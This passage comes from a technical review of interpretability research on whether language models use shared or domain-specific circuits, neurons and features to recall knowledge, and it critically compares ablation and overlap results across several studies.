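Much of the overlap between component circuits comes from MLP blocks. A block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, and its score reflects their combined effect, so blocks tend to outrank heads whatever the task. The model has only 26 blocks, and under EAP-IG the top 10 per cent of its components for a prompt include 20 to 24 of them on average, depending on the task. Any two sets of 23 blocks from a total of 26 must share at least 20, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.77. A model that has lost 23 of its 26 MLP blocks can probably do very little, so specificity should be near zero.

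Smaller circuits are a fairer test. When Li and Subramani kept the top 5 per cent, circuits in Gemma 2 2B had about 11 components, all of them MLP blocks. Two random sets of 11 blocks would share four or five. Five of the six task circuits shared an average of six to nine blocks with the others, which is more than chance would predict. The addition circuit shared only four, about the number expected by chance, even though the average over all tasks suggests a common core.

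Addition was also the exception when they kept only the components that appeared in every prompt's circuit and divided each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components. For every task except addition, ablating the shared components did the most harm, and ablating the exclusive components of one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks about as much as that task. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. So a component circuit can be specific to its task, at least for a task as distinctive as arithmetic.

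In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three of its roughly 670 attention heads. Random circuits of this size would almost never share a head across all six tasks, so the overlap in heads is unlikely to be due to chance. One of the three, in layer 4, is an attention sink, which sends about three-quarters of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text and a tenth to the prompt. Another, in layer 15, attends to the tokens the task depends on, such as the digits in addition or the names in indirect object identification. The third, in layer 9, divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. None of these functions involves stored facts. The function of the 14 shared MLP blocks is unknown.

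The choice of scoring method changes a circuit more than the choice of task does. The component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 between different tasks under EAP-IG. RelP selects fewer MLP blocks, and ablating its component circuits removes only 11 per cent of the model's accuracy beyond the effect of a random ablation. The low specificity of these circuits means little because they hardly affect their own tasks. Their specificity averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

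None of the six tasks is a domain of knowledge. The science questions come closest, but the way Li and Subramani paired their prompts mostly hides the recall of scientific facts. The second prompt in each pair repeats the question but reorders the answer options. If the options follow the question, the model's activations on the question are identical in both prompts, so any recall there scores zero. The remaining circuit describes how the model evaluates the options and matches one to a letter. This would explain why, under RelP, the science questions have an index between 0.46 and 0.86 with the colour question, which uses the same format but requires no science. Component circuits for chemistry and history would probably overlap heavily too, since circuits for logic and science questions do, but the study did not show this.

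### A bottleneck in the first layer

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, tested recall directly on 493 facts from ten domains spanning geography, science, history and culture, comparing three sizes of Pythia with three sizes of Qwen2.5. The two families differ in how their attention heads work. A head compares a query for the information needed at the current position with a key at each earlier position, then copies values from the positions that match. In Pythia, every head computes its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set to save memory. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so each set serves seven heads.

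Venkatesh ablated heads in descending order of importance until the model had lost 80 per cent of its accuracy. To compare model sizes fairly, he used the facts that all three models in a family knew (84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5). He also ablated attention in whole layers.

| Model | Heads in the model | Ablations for an 80% loss | Loss from ablating layer-0 attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 | not given |
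| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 50 | 30% at most |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 93 | 30% at most |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 or 8 | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 92.8% |

Recall in the two larger Qwen models therefore depends almost completely on attention in the first layer (layer 0). But in the two larger Pythia models, recall of these facts survived the loss of any one layer's attention. The smallest Pythia model reached the threshold only after losing nearly every head, and a set that large hardly counts as a circuit.

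Some of Venkatesh's figures conflict. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, he gives eight ablations in the text but one in the results table. He attributes the 97.2 and 92.8 per cent losses to a single set of keys and values in one place and to all the heads in the layer in another. The figures for the larger Pythia models also conflict. On all 357 facts that Pythia-6.9B recalled, four ablations were enough instead of 93, and ablating layer 16 removed every correct answer. But the 357 include the 84 shared facts, and ablating any single layer removed at most 30 per cent of those 84, so some correct answers should have survived. At the least, the spread of recall across Pythia's heads seems to depend heavily on which facts Venkatesh tested.

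The counts also exaggerate the contrast between the families, because one ablation in Qwen2.5 can disable the six or seven heads that share a set. Some contrast remains, however, since 50 heads in Pythia-1.4B are as many as three whole layers contain. The prompts also had Pythia complete sentences and Qwen2.5 answer questions, and the two families had different training data and tokenizers. Venkatesh acknowledges that only a pair of models trained identically except for their attention could isolate its effect.

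He chose facts from ten domains but does not report results by domain. The total for Qwen2.5-1.5B still shows that the damage was widespread. Its accuracy after the ablation was 1.7 per cent, or about eight of the 493 facts, so even if all eight belonged to a single domain, the model would have lost everything in the other nine. The 7-billion-parameter model still answered about 24 correctly. If the domains are roughly equal in size, these could be most of its earlier correct answers in one domain, so the ablation might have largely spared that domain. For the smallest Qwen model and Pythia, the totals give almost no information about how the damage was distributed across domains.

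The first layer of Qwen2.5 thus meets the first condition for a bottleneck, at least in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but fails the second. Venkatesh ran the same experiment on indirect object identification, where both names are in the prompt, so the model does not need to recall anything. In both larger models, the most important head was again in layer 0. Ablating it made the 1.5-billion-parameter model prefer the wrong name and removed 89.6 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's preference for the right one.

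As a control, he ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that models can tolerate the loss of a head, but not what else they lose along with layer 0. Tokens first exchange information in layer 0 attention, and every later layer works on the result, so without it the model may be unable to process ordinary text at all. Measuring how well the ablated model predicts everyday sentences would test this.

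### Where recall sits in different model families

Minyeong Choe and colleagues, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, also found that early attention is unusually important in Qwen models. They applied causal tracing to 17 models, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the output of early MLP blocks at the entity's last token recovered much of the answer's probability. In Qwen2.5, restoring early attention also had a large effect, peaking around the fourth layer rather than the first. Models that DeepSeek built on Qwen or LLaMA generally resembled their base model, so further training seems to mostly leave recall in the same place.

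Choe and colleagues' results count against grouped-query attention as the explanation. The LLaMA models they tested also use it, but most of them rely on early MLP blocks, as GPT-2 does. The models' number of heads, MLP size and vocabulary did not account for the difference either. To test whether Qwen needs early attention to combine the pieces of a long name, such as "Berlin" and "Wall", they repeated the tracing with single-token entities. Early attention was still more important in Qwen than in GPT-type models.

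Two further tests gave opposite results for Qwen. In the first, Choe and colleagues restored the entity's vector but kept the output of either attention or the MLP block corrupted at the layer where that part had its strongest effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping attention corrupted cut the effect by 8 per cent, while keeping the MLP block corrupted cut it by 84 per cent. The figures for LLaMA 3.2 1B were similar, at 11 and 89 per cent. In the second test, they zeroed the attention or MLP output in five consecutive layers and measured the enrichment of the entity, much as Geva and colleagues had done. Zeroing early attention in Qwen greatly reduced enrichment.

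They trust the second test more because information can travel around a single blocked attention layer. This is plausible, but it would mean that even the layer with the strongest effect is not indispensable. The second test also did not divide the model families cleanly, since zeroing early attention greatly reduced enrichment in LLaMA 3.2 3B too. The evidence suggests that early attention contributes more to recall in Qwen2.5 than in GPT-2, but it is too mixed to conclude that Qwen2.5 stores its facts there.

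Hochman and colleagues found that recall is spread over many layers, which is consistent with the result for Qwen2.5. They traced only the entity's vector, whereas Venkatesh removed attention from a layer that supplies input to all the later ones. A model can spread its facts over many layers and still need its first layer to process the prompt.

### A head for capital cities

An earlier study points to a head that serves one particular domain. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and asked for the capital of Poland. The model could repeat London or recall Warsaw. To find the heads responsible for recall, they calculated how strongly each head's output favoured the true capital over the false one. In Pythia-1.4B, they chose head 7 in layer 15, which they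 called the memory head.

Yu and colleagues then multiplied the head's contribution by −0.7, so that the head worked against the answers it normally promotes. Over 62,992 combinations of country and false capital, the model's use of the false capital rose from 26 to 86 per cent, and its use of the true one fell from 43 to 4 per cent. The head's weights also suggested a link to geography, since many of the tokens it promotes most strongly are geographical.

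This seems hard to reconcile with Venkatesh's result for the same model, where removing most of the recall took 50 ablations. But the experiments differ in two ways. Yu and colleagues reversed the head's contribution, which is stronger than switching it off. Their prompts, unlike Venkatesh's, also contained a rival answer, so a modest change could be enough to switch the model's answer from Warsaw to London.

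Yu and colleagues next tried the same head, with the same multiplier, on CounterFact, a dataset covering many kinds of facts. One example begins with the false claim that Google developed the Apple A5 chip. This time the model gave both true and false answers less often, and more of its output was neither. The researchers suggest that the method failed to promote the false answers because the head holds geographical knowledge, while CounterFact also covers names and dates.

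The failure has other possible explanations. The head and the multiplier came from prompts about one relation, "capital of", in one format, and CounterFact differs from those prompts in relation, wording and domain at once. If the head served geography in general, the intervention should still have worked on the places in CounterFact, but the published result combines all types of facts, so we can't tell whether it did. The drop in true answers also suggests that the head affects recall outside geography, or at least that reversing it disturbs the model more widely. Another head in Pythia-1.4B had a similar effect on answers about capital cities, although the tokens it promotes showed no clear connection with geography. The study therefore gives good evidence that the head helps the model recall capitals, but weaker evidence that it is specific to geography.

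### Knowledge or any computation

The components most likely to affect every domain are the first attention layer in the larger Qwen2.5 models and the MLP blocks that appear in nearly every circuit. Both also matter for tasks that require no stored knowledge, so on present evidence the common bottleneck is for computation in general rather than for knowledge specifically. A bottleneck specific to knowledge could still exist, such as a group of middle-layer heads that extracts answers about chemistry, geography and history but isn't used to copy names. The general-purpose heads that Hakimi and colleagues found in OLMo-7B are candidates worth testing.

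A damage matrix could show whether attention heads and MLP blocks form a common knowledge bottleneck if it included a task without recall, such as copying names or predicting ordinary text. Ablating a knowledge bottleneck would badly damage recall in every domain but have little effect on that task. Tasks without recall would also help researchers interpret the overlap between circuits. If a chemistry circuit and a history circuit share 14 MLP blocks, and the circuits for addition and name copying also contain those blocks, the overlap is not evidence of anything specific to chemistry or history. Researchers would have to remove such blocks from both circuits before calculating the Jaccard index, or look inside the blocks, where the two domains may use different neurons.

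## Whether individual neurons specialise by domain

Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were far more specific to a task than their component circuits, which suggests that domains might also separate at the level of neurons. This inference is limited because addition and name copying are different operations, whereas the prompts about gold and France both require the model to recall a fact. Other researchers have compared the neurons used for school subjects, languages and kinds of reasoning, but their conclusions seem to conflict. Those studies used models that run every token through every neuron, unlike mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of each block for each token.

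### Overlap between school subjects

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, looked for the neurons relevant to individual questions. Their main model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with about 352,000 neurons. They used 552 high-school questions in biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography, and 600 questions in six languages about topics such as birthplaces and employers. All the questions were multiple choice, so the model only had to produce a letter, even when the answer was a phrase.

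For each question, they estimated how much the probability of the right letter changes as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. Many high-scoring neurons turned up whatever the topic. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each score by

$$\log \frac{\text{number of questions}}{\text{number of questions that select the neuron} + 1}$$

which shrinks as a neuron becomes more common, and they discarded neurons selected for more than 30 per cent of the questions. This left about 13 neurons for an exam question and 15 for a language question.

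They then pooled the neurons for each subject and each language and counted how many neurons the pools shared. School subjects overlapped more than languages did. Geography and biology were among the pairs with high overlap, as were Chinese and Japanese. Each subject's pool contains at most about 1,300 neurons, and two random sets of that size would share about five, so even a modest overlap would be well above chance. The method also penalises neurons that many questions share, so the true overlap is probably larger. The gap between subjects and languages is surprising because the questions in all six languages cover the same five relations, while chemistry and geography questions have much less content in common.

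Chen and colleagues also report "localized regions" for the school subjects and compare them with functional areas in the brain. They plotted the selected neurons by layer and by number within the layer, and most were in layers 15 to 18 or around layer 30. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, because renumbering the neurons together with their weights leaves the model unchanged. The plot can therefore show that some layers matter more than others for chemistry, but neurons with nearby numbers in a layer do not form a region as neighbouring brain cells do.

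A layer-by-layer comparison suggests that the amount of sharing depends on depth. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam that includes chemistry and history but has no separate geography section. For each subject, they took the 500 neurons in each layer that were most active on average at the last token of the prompt.

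In layer 5, almost all pairs of subjects overlapped heavily. In layers 15 and 25, related subjects formed blocks with high overlap, while unrelated ones shared fewer neurons. This pattern was clearest in layer 25, although unrelated subjects still had many neurons in common there. By layer 35, overlap had risen again and the blocks were less distinct. Each layer has about 11,000 neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share about 23.

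The heavy overlap in early layers, which Pan and colleagues attribute to representations common to all subjects, may simply result from measuring neurons at the last position. Early in the model, attention has brought little of the question to that position, and the token there is probably the same in every prompt. Near the output, the model is preparing to produce a letter. The most active neurons would therefore be similar at both ends of the model even if chemistry and history used entirely different neurons elsewhere. Geva and colleagues found that enrichment happens at the entity's own tokens, so a comparison of early layers would need to measure neurons at those tokens.

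Pan and colleagues next amplified each subject's neurons, multiplying the activations of the top 100 by 1.5 and those of the next 400 by 1.2. They did this in the 21 layers where amplification had helped on a separate set of questions. Overall accuracy rose from 31.56 to 32.92 per cent. Chemistry gained 5.29 points, history did not change and philosophy lost 4.95. When they applied the same kind of intervention to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the average gain was only 0.45 points and chemistry lost 0.44. They did not report how amplifying chemistry's neurons affects history, so these gains don't show whether the neurons are specialised. Before the intervention, the smaller model answered only 12.78 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly, on an exam where most questions have ten options. Its "chemistry neurons" are active when it processes text about chemistry, but with a score that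 low they can't have much to do with recalling the right answer.

In the same paper, Pan and colleagues trained a small network to decide how strongly to amplify each neuron for a given question, then compared the 100 neurons it amplified most for different questions. Two chemistry questions about different concepts had an overlap of 0.88. The first of them had an overlap of 0.81 with a mathematics question and 0.45 with an economics question. The overlap between chemistry and mathematics was therefore almost as high as the overlap within chemistry, though a handful of questions can't establish a pattern.

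### Readable and separable domains

The most active neurons may be active on every domain, so Armstrong and colleagues instead looked for neurons that prefer one domain. They used the domain share described earlier, which is 0.25 for a neuron with no preference among four domains, and counted a neuron as strongly selective if its highest share was above 0.60. None of the 939,008 neurons in their three models, which have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters each, exceeded that threshold. In every model, 99 per cent of the neurons had a highest share of 0.388 or less.

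This is good evidence against neurons that are active only for one broad academic field. It is weaker evidence against neurons that store one field's facts, because Armstrong and colleagues averaged activity over all the tokens of a question. Suppose that a neuron has an activity of 10 on the name of a chemical element and 0.2 on every other word. In a question of 40 tokens that names one element, its average is

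$$\frac{10 + 39 \times 0.2}{40} = 0.445$$

If the neuron's average is 0.2 in each of the other three domains, its chemistry share is 0.445/1.045, or 0.43. This is well below the threshold, even though the neuron responds fifty times more strongly to elements than to anything else.

The domains are also broad. The biomedical domain includes chemistry, biology, anatomy and clinical knowledge, and another domain includes history, law, philosophy and economics. The experiment therefore could not have found a division between chemistry and biology, or between history and law. The fourth domain, elementary science, overlaps with others in content. A chemistry neuron could be active on both biomedical and elementary science questions, which would keep its share of either one low.

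For each domain, Armstrong and colleagues then switched off the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest shares. Accuracy in that domain fell by an average of 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points more than under random ablation, depending on the model, and accuracy in the other domains fell by 3.1 to 7.6 points more. They describe these results as flat and state that the first loss is at most 2.4 times the second in every model. This is inconsistent with their own ranges. In the model where other domains lost 3.1 points, the targeted domain lost at least 12.1, or at least 3.9 times as much. The figure of 2.4 matches the ratio of the upper ends of the two ranges, 18.1 and 7.6. They also describe the academic damage as no different from that of random ablation at any set size, which is hard to reconcile with a net loss of 12 points.

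So the damage was partly selective, at least on average, but it may not have been selective for every domain. Ablating the elementary science neurons harmed all four domains. For the other three sets of neurons, Armstrong and colleagues report about as much damage outside the domain as inside it. They suggest that elementary science questions rely on everyday vocabulary and common sense, which the other domains also need.

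Even so, the models represent which domain a question belongs to. Armstrong and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, and it identified a question's domain correctly more than 85 per cent of the time. Domains that a probe can identify from the activations are readable, but they are not necessarily separable, which would mean that researchers could remove the units one domain depends on and leave the others intact.

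A simple model shows why. Suppose that each of $n$ neurons is slightly more active for chemistry than for history, by an amount $\delta$, and that its activity varies from question to question with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the neurons vary independently, adding up their activities separates the two domains by

$$d = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations. With $\delta/\sigma = 0.05$, a single neuron would identify the domain correctly about 51 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Ten thousand of them give $d = 5$ and an accuracy of about 99 per cent. Switching off 200 of the neurons lowers $d$ only to 4.95. Real neurons do not vary independently, so the gain from adding more of them is smaller, but a probe can still read a domain from many weak preferences when there is no small set of neurons to remove.

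A probe may also pick up on the wording. A question that mentions acids and electrons is recognisably about chemistry, whether or not the model knows the answer. A test by Chen and colleagues had a similar problem. When they used only the neurons they had found for a subject to choose among four answers, accuracy was about the same as the whole model's: 96 per cent for both in biology, 67 compared with 71 per cent in chemistry, and 89 per cent for both in geography. But they had replaced the three wrong answers with answers from other domains, so recognising which option sounded like chemistry could have been enough to answer a chemistry question. The test also had only about 20 questions per subject.

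### The contrast with languages and code

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same method to English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and this time found sets of neurons that they could remove selectively. They assessed the damage on ordinary text instead of exam questions, as the rise in negative log-likelihood, measured in nats. Each extra nat divides the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 2.7.

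| | Academic domains | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.60 | none | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Jaccard index between two sets (chance: 0.010) | at most 0.0015 for five pairs, 0.0115 to 0.0162 for the sixth | at most 0.0029 |
| Average damage to the set's own domain | 12.1 to 18.1 points of accuracy | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Average damage to the other domains | 3.1 to 7.6 points of accuracy | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |

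Ablating the Chinese neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which divides the probability of the correct token by more than 5,000. The loss on English rose by 0.013 nats. Ablating a quarter as many neurons (2,293) still raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats.

The Jaccard index does not show this difference. It is close to zero both for languages, where the damage is almost completely selective, and for most pairs of academic domains, where the damage spreads. Judging by overlap alone, one might conclude that chemistry and history are as separate as Chinese and English. Most values in both columns are also below chance because of the scoring rule.

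Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese text consists largely of tokens that rarely appear in English text, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts some neurons but not others. Questions about respiration and about differential equations are both in English and share most of their words, so training would adjust many of the same neurons for both. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by training models on different mixtures of text. The averaging problem is another reason to expect the contrast. A neuron that responds to Chinese characters is active at nearly every token of a Chinese passage, while a neuron that responds to chemical elements may be active at one token in forty.

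It is also unclear how much the language result has to do with knowledge. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, where the model selects its next word. Without the Chinese neurons, the model may still store the fact that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 but be unable to state it in Chinese.

Neurons can look selective only because the effects of removing them were tested on too few domains. On ordinary text, the code, English and Chinese neurons each seemed to matter almost exclusively for their own domain. Armstrong and colleagues then gave the ablated models 150 mathematics problems in English. Removing the code neurons cut accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than a random ablation did. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the English neurons cut accuracy by 13.3 points, and removing the Chinese neurons cut it by 10.0.

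### Separate neurons for kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues studied larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and concluded that neurons specialise more by domain. They grouped their 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, following the networks that neuroscientists distinguish in the human brain. The overlap percentages in the table are Jaccard indices averaged over six models, and the overlap expected by chance is 0.05 per cent. The damage figures are the points of accuracy that other tasks lost when the researchers disrupted the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for a task in that domain.

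| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Damage within the domain | Damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overlap between domains is 20 to 94 times what chance would produce, so some of the most important neurons serve several domains. The damage was heavier within every domain than outside it, although for social reasoning the grouping could have produced the difference by chance (p = 0.074).

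Han and colleagues did not remove the neurons in this experiment. They replaced each neuron's activation with the value it would have had for a similar problem with a different answer, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, they also replaced the activations with averages. The damage within language then fell from 19.6 points to 6.2, within formal reasoning from 32.9 to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The damage outside the domain was about 0.6 points in each case. The neurons remained selective, but the model could do most physical reasoning without them.

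Most of the tasks test skills more than stored facts. They include making a verb agree with its subject, adding numbers, predicting the output of a short program and inferring how someone feels after losing a competition. A few come close to testing factual knowledge, such as whether toffee or ground pottery dissolves in water, or that sapphires are gems. But the solubility task belongs to the physical domain and the gem task to the language domain, and no task covers geography or history. The clean separation of language from the other domains may only be a separation of grammar from everything else a model does, in which case it would not show that facts about different subjects, such as gold and France, use different neurons.

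Besides the comparison with GPT-2, the researchers checked whether the neurons merely follow the topic of the text. They grouped the tasks automatically by shared neurons and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a random grouping scores about 0. This grouping scored 0.78, while grouping the tasks by sentence similarity, measured with a separate language model, scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still tended to share neurons after the researchers controlled for sentence similarity, but this link was only about a third as strong as when they controlled for cruder measures of vocabulary. Topic and wording therefore seem to explain only part of the pattern.

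Han and colleagues found that mathematics and code share many neurons, and Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that removing code neurons harms performance in mathematics. The two groups used different models and different ways of choosing neurons, so this overlap is probably one of the more reliable results in the field, though it again concerns a skill.

### Whether neurons found in one domain work in another

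Another way to test for specialisation is to find neurons that serve a function in one domain and check whether they serve it in others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran this test on neurons whose activity predicts that the model will answer wrongly. Earlier research had used general-knowledge questions to identify such neurons, which made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total. If a model had a single internal signal for not knowing something, these neurons should also predict errors about law and science.

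The experiment covered five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. For each input, Vaddi and Vaddi recorded every neuron's contribution, calculated as its activation multiplied by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. For each domain, they trained a classifier to predict the model's errors from as few neurons as possible, and they tested each classifier on all six domains. Each score is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

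The classifiers averaged 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 in other domains, a little better than guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons for different types of knowledge.

The domains also differ in the kind of answer they require. The general-knowledge questions ask for a name or a fact, the finance task asks whether a sentence sounds positive or negative, the moral task asks for a judgement, and the code task asks whether a program has a security flaw. Errors in one task may therefore have little in common with errors in another. A classifier can also rely on a bias in the model's answers. If a model wrongly calls many safe programs unsafe, neurons that promote the word for "unsafe" will predict its errors on the code task but not on trivia. Comparing trivia questions about chemistry and history in the same format would be a much better test of whether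 different knowledge involves different neurons.

The neurons that such a classifier uses also depend on the random seed. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained the classifiers on the same domain with different seeds, the selected sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.467. Several sets of neurons seem to predict errors about equally well, so the overlap between two domains' error neurons would have to be well below 0.467 to suggest a difference between the domains. The classifiers also only read the neurons' activations. The researchers did not switch the neurons off in one domain to see whether errors changed in another.

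Pruning removes most of a model's neurons, usually to save computation, and works only if the remaining neurons are enough. In *DART-ing Through the Drift*, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) choose which neurons to keep while the model is running. They add up each neuron's squared activation over a stretch of text and keep the neurons with the highest totals in each layer. If different topics use different neurons, a selection made on one topic should fail on another.

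Tyagi and colleagues report that when a text moved to a new topic, a model pruned to the neurons chosen from the opening produced incoherent output, while the complete model remained coherent. The output of the last attention layer changed direction sharply in the complete model between tokens 425 and 475, where the topic changed, but much less in the pruned model. They use such changes in direction as a signal to select the neurons again.

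This suggests that different passages need partly different neurons, but the difference might not come from the domain, because a new passage can also bring a new style, new names or a different kind of sentence. A model that had lost only its knowledge of chemistry should still write fluently but get the chemistry wrong, so incoherent output suggests that the pruning removed neurons needed for ordinary writing. Tyagi and colleagues' method assumes that only the neurons belonging to a knowledge domain become active when the model reads about that domain. The evidence from school subjects doesn't support so strong a claim, since even unrelated subjects shared many active neurons.

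### Why the studies disagree

The choice of neurons probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues compared several versions of their method on the same model and exam questions, which tests this directly. The table shows how much switching off the neurons selected for a question changed the probability of the correct answer, both for that question and for questions from unrelated fields.

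| How they chose the neurons | Same question | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the answer only | −82.8% | −74.1% |
| Penalty for common neurons, but without discarding the most common | −59.3% | −33.6% |
| Penalty, and most common neurons discarded | −27.7% | −5.0% |

The neurons with the most influence on one answer were nearly as important for answers in other fields. Removing the common neurons from the set made the damage much more selective but only a third as large. Researchers studying the same model will therefore tend to find sharing if they rank neurons by influence and separation if they rank them by distinctiveness. Chen and colleagues found that the common neurons promote option letters, punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "for". Much of the overlap between exam subjects may therefore come from neurons involved in answering multiple-choice questions.

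The remaining selective neurons might be specific to a single fact, or even to the wording of a question, rather than to a domain. Chen and colleagues chose them separately for each question and compared the damage with that in other fields, but they did not test whether the neurons for one chemistry question also matter for another.

The number of neurons matters as well, and it brings the two most opposed studies closer together. Han and colleagues describe their models as modular on the basis of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, while Armstrong and colleagues removed 2 per cent and concluded that academic domains are not separable. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues repeated their ablations with larger sets:

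| Neurons disrupted | Damage within the domain | Damage to other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

At 2 per cent, the expected ratio is between 2.6 and 4.7. Armstrong and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of at most 2.4 in one model and at least 3.9 in another. The two studies therefore measured roughly similar selectivity, although one paper calls its result modular and the other calls its result flat. The comparison is loose because the tasks, models and type of ablation differ, but it suggests that any specialisation is a matter of degree and is strongest in a small group of neurons.

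The overlap between sets of neurons follows the same trend. In Han and colleagues' models, overlap within a domain was 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 per cent. Pan and colleagues' sets of 500 neurons contain about 4.5 per cent of a layer, so heavy sharing between school subjects would be expected at that size, though smaller sets might have shown less.

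How broad the domains are and how much they differ could explain part of the remaining difference. Grammar and arithmetic, for example, are further apart than biomedicine and elementary science. Pan and colleagues' blocks of related subjects fit this explanation, since subjects would appear to share more within a block than across blocks. The evidence on chemistry, geography and history is incomplete. Chen and colleagues tested chemistry and geography but not history. Pan and colleagues included chemistry and history but did not test whether one subject's neurons matter for the other, and Armstrong and colleagues merged both subjects into larger groups. None of them measured how much removing the neurons that matter most for the chemistry answer "Au" impairs a model's ability to give the history answer "1989".

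Task format creates overlap between domains when every answer is a letter, and apparent separation when each domain has its own task, as in the research on hallucination neurons. Prompts that all call for a short factual completion would avoid the apparent separation, and would also avoid the overlap if the answers were words from different categories.

The evidence that larger models are more specialised is mixed. Removing language neurons did more damage in the larger models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, but they tested only three models, each from a different family. Among Han and colleagues' six models, size made no consistent difference. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them was lowest, at 3.5, in the smallest model and in one with 70 billion parameters, and highest, at 5.9, in one with 32 billion. A model's ability to do the task may matter more than its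 size, since the neurons that are active when it can't reliably answer a chemistry question may differ from those it would use if it could.

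## Whether learned features are shared across domains

Neurons may be the wrong unit for this question because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Chemistry and history can therefore use the same neuron without sharing any knowledge. Features are an attempt to separate these concepts, so overlap between features should be better evidence of shared knowledge. Li and Subramani found that feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neuron circuits, but they compared tasks rather than domains.

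### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that takes a vector from inside the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer, and rebuilds it from a small number of parts. In the notation of Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, it computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

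where $h$ is the model's vector and $\tilde{h}$ the reconstruction. The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, often by a factor of 32 or more, and each of its entries is the activity of one feature. The function $f$ removes negative values, and in the TopK variety it keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Training brings $\tilde{h}$ close to $h$ while holding almost all of $z$ at zero. The result is a dictionary of features, and the length of $z$ is its width. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely.

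A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features can stand in for the block's neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

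### Building and reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features are active on one prompt and how each affects the others and the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it by replacing the MLP blocks with transcoder features. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the version made of features predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of prompts. For each graph, they therefore add error terms that restore the original values on that prompt, and they freeze the attention patterns.

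The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Feature $s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them on that prompt. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 5 and its weight towards a "say Austin" feature is 0.4, it adds 2 to that feature's input. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely next tokens.

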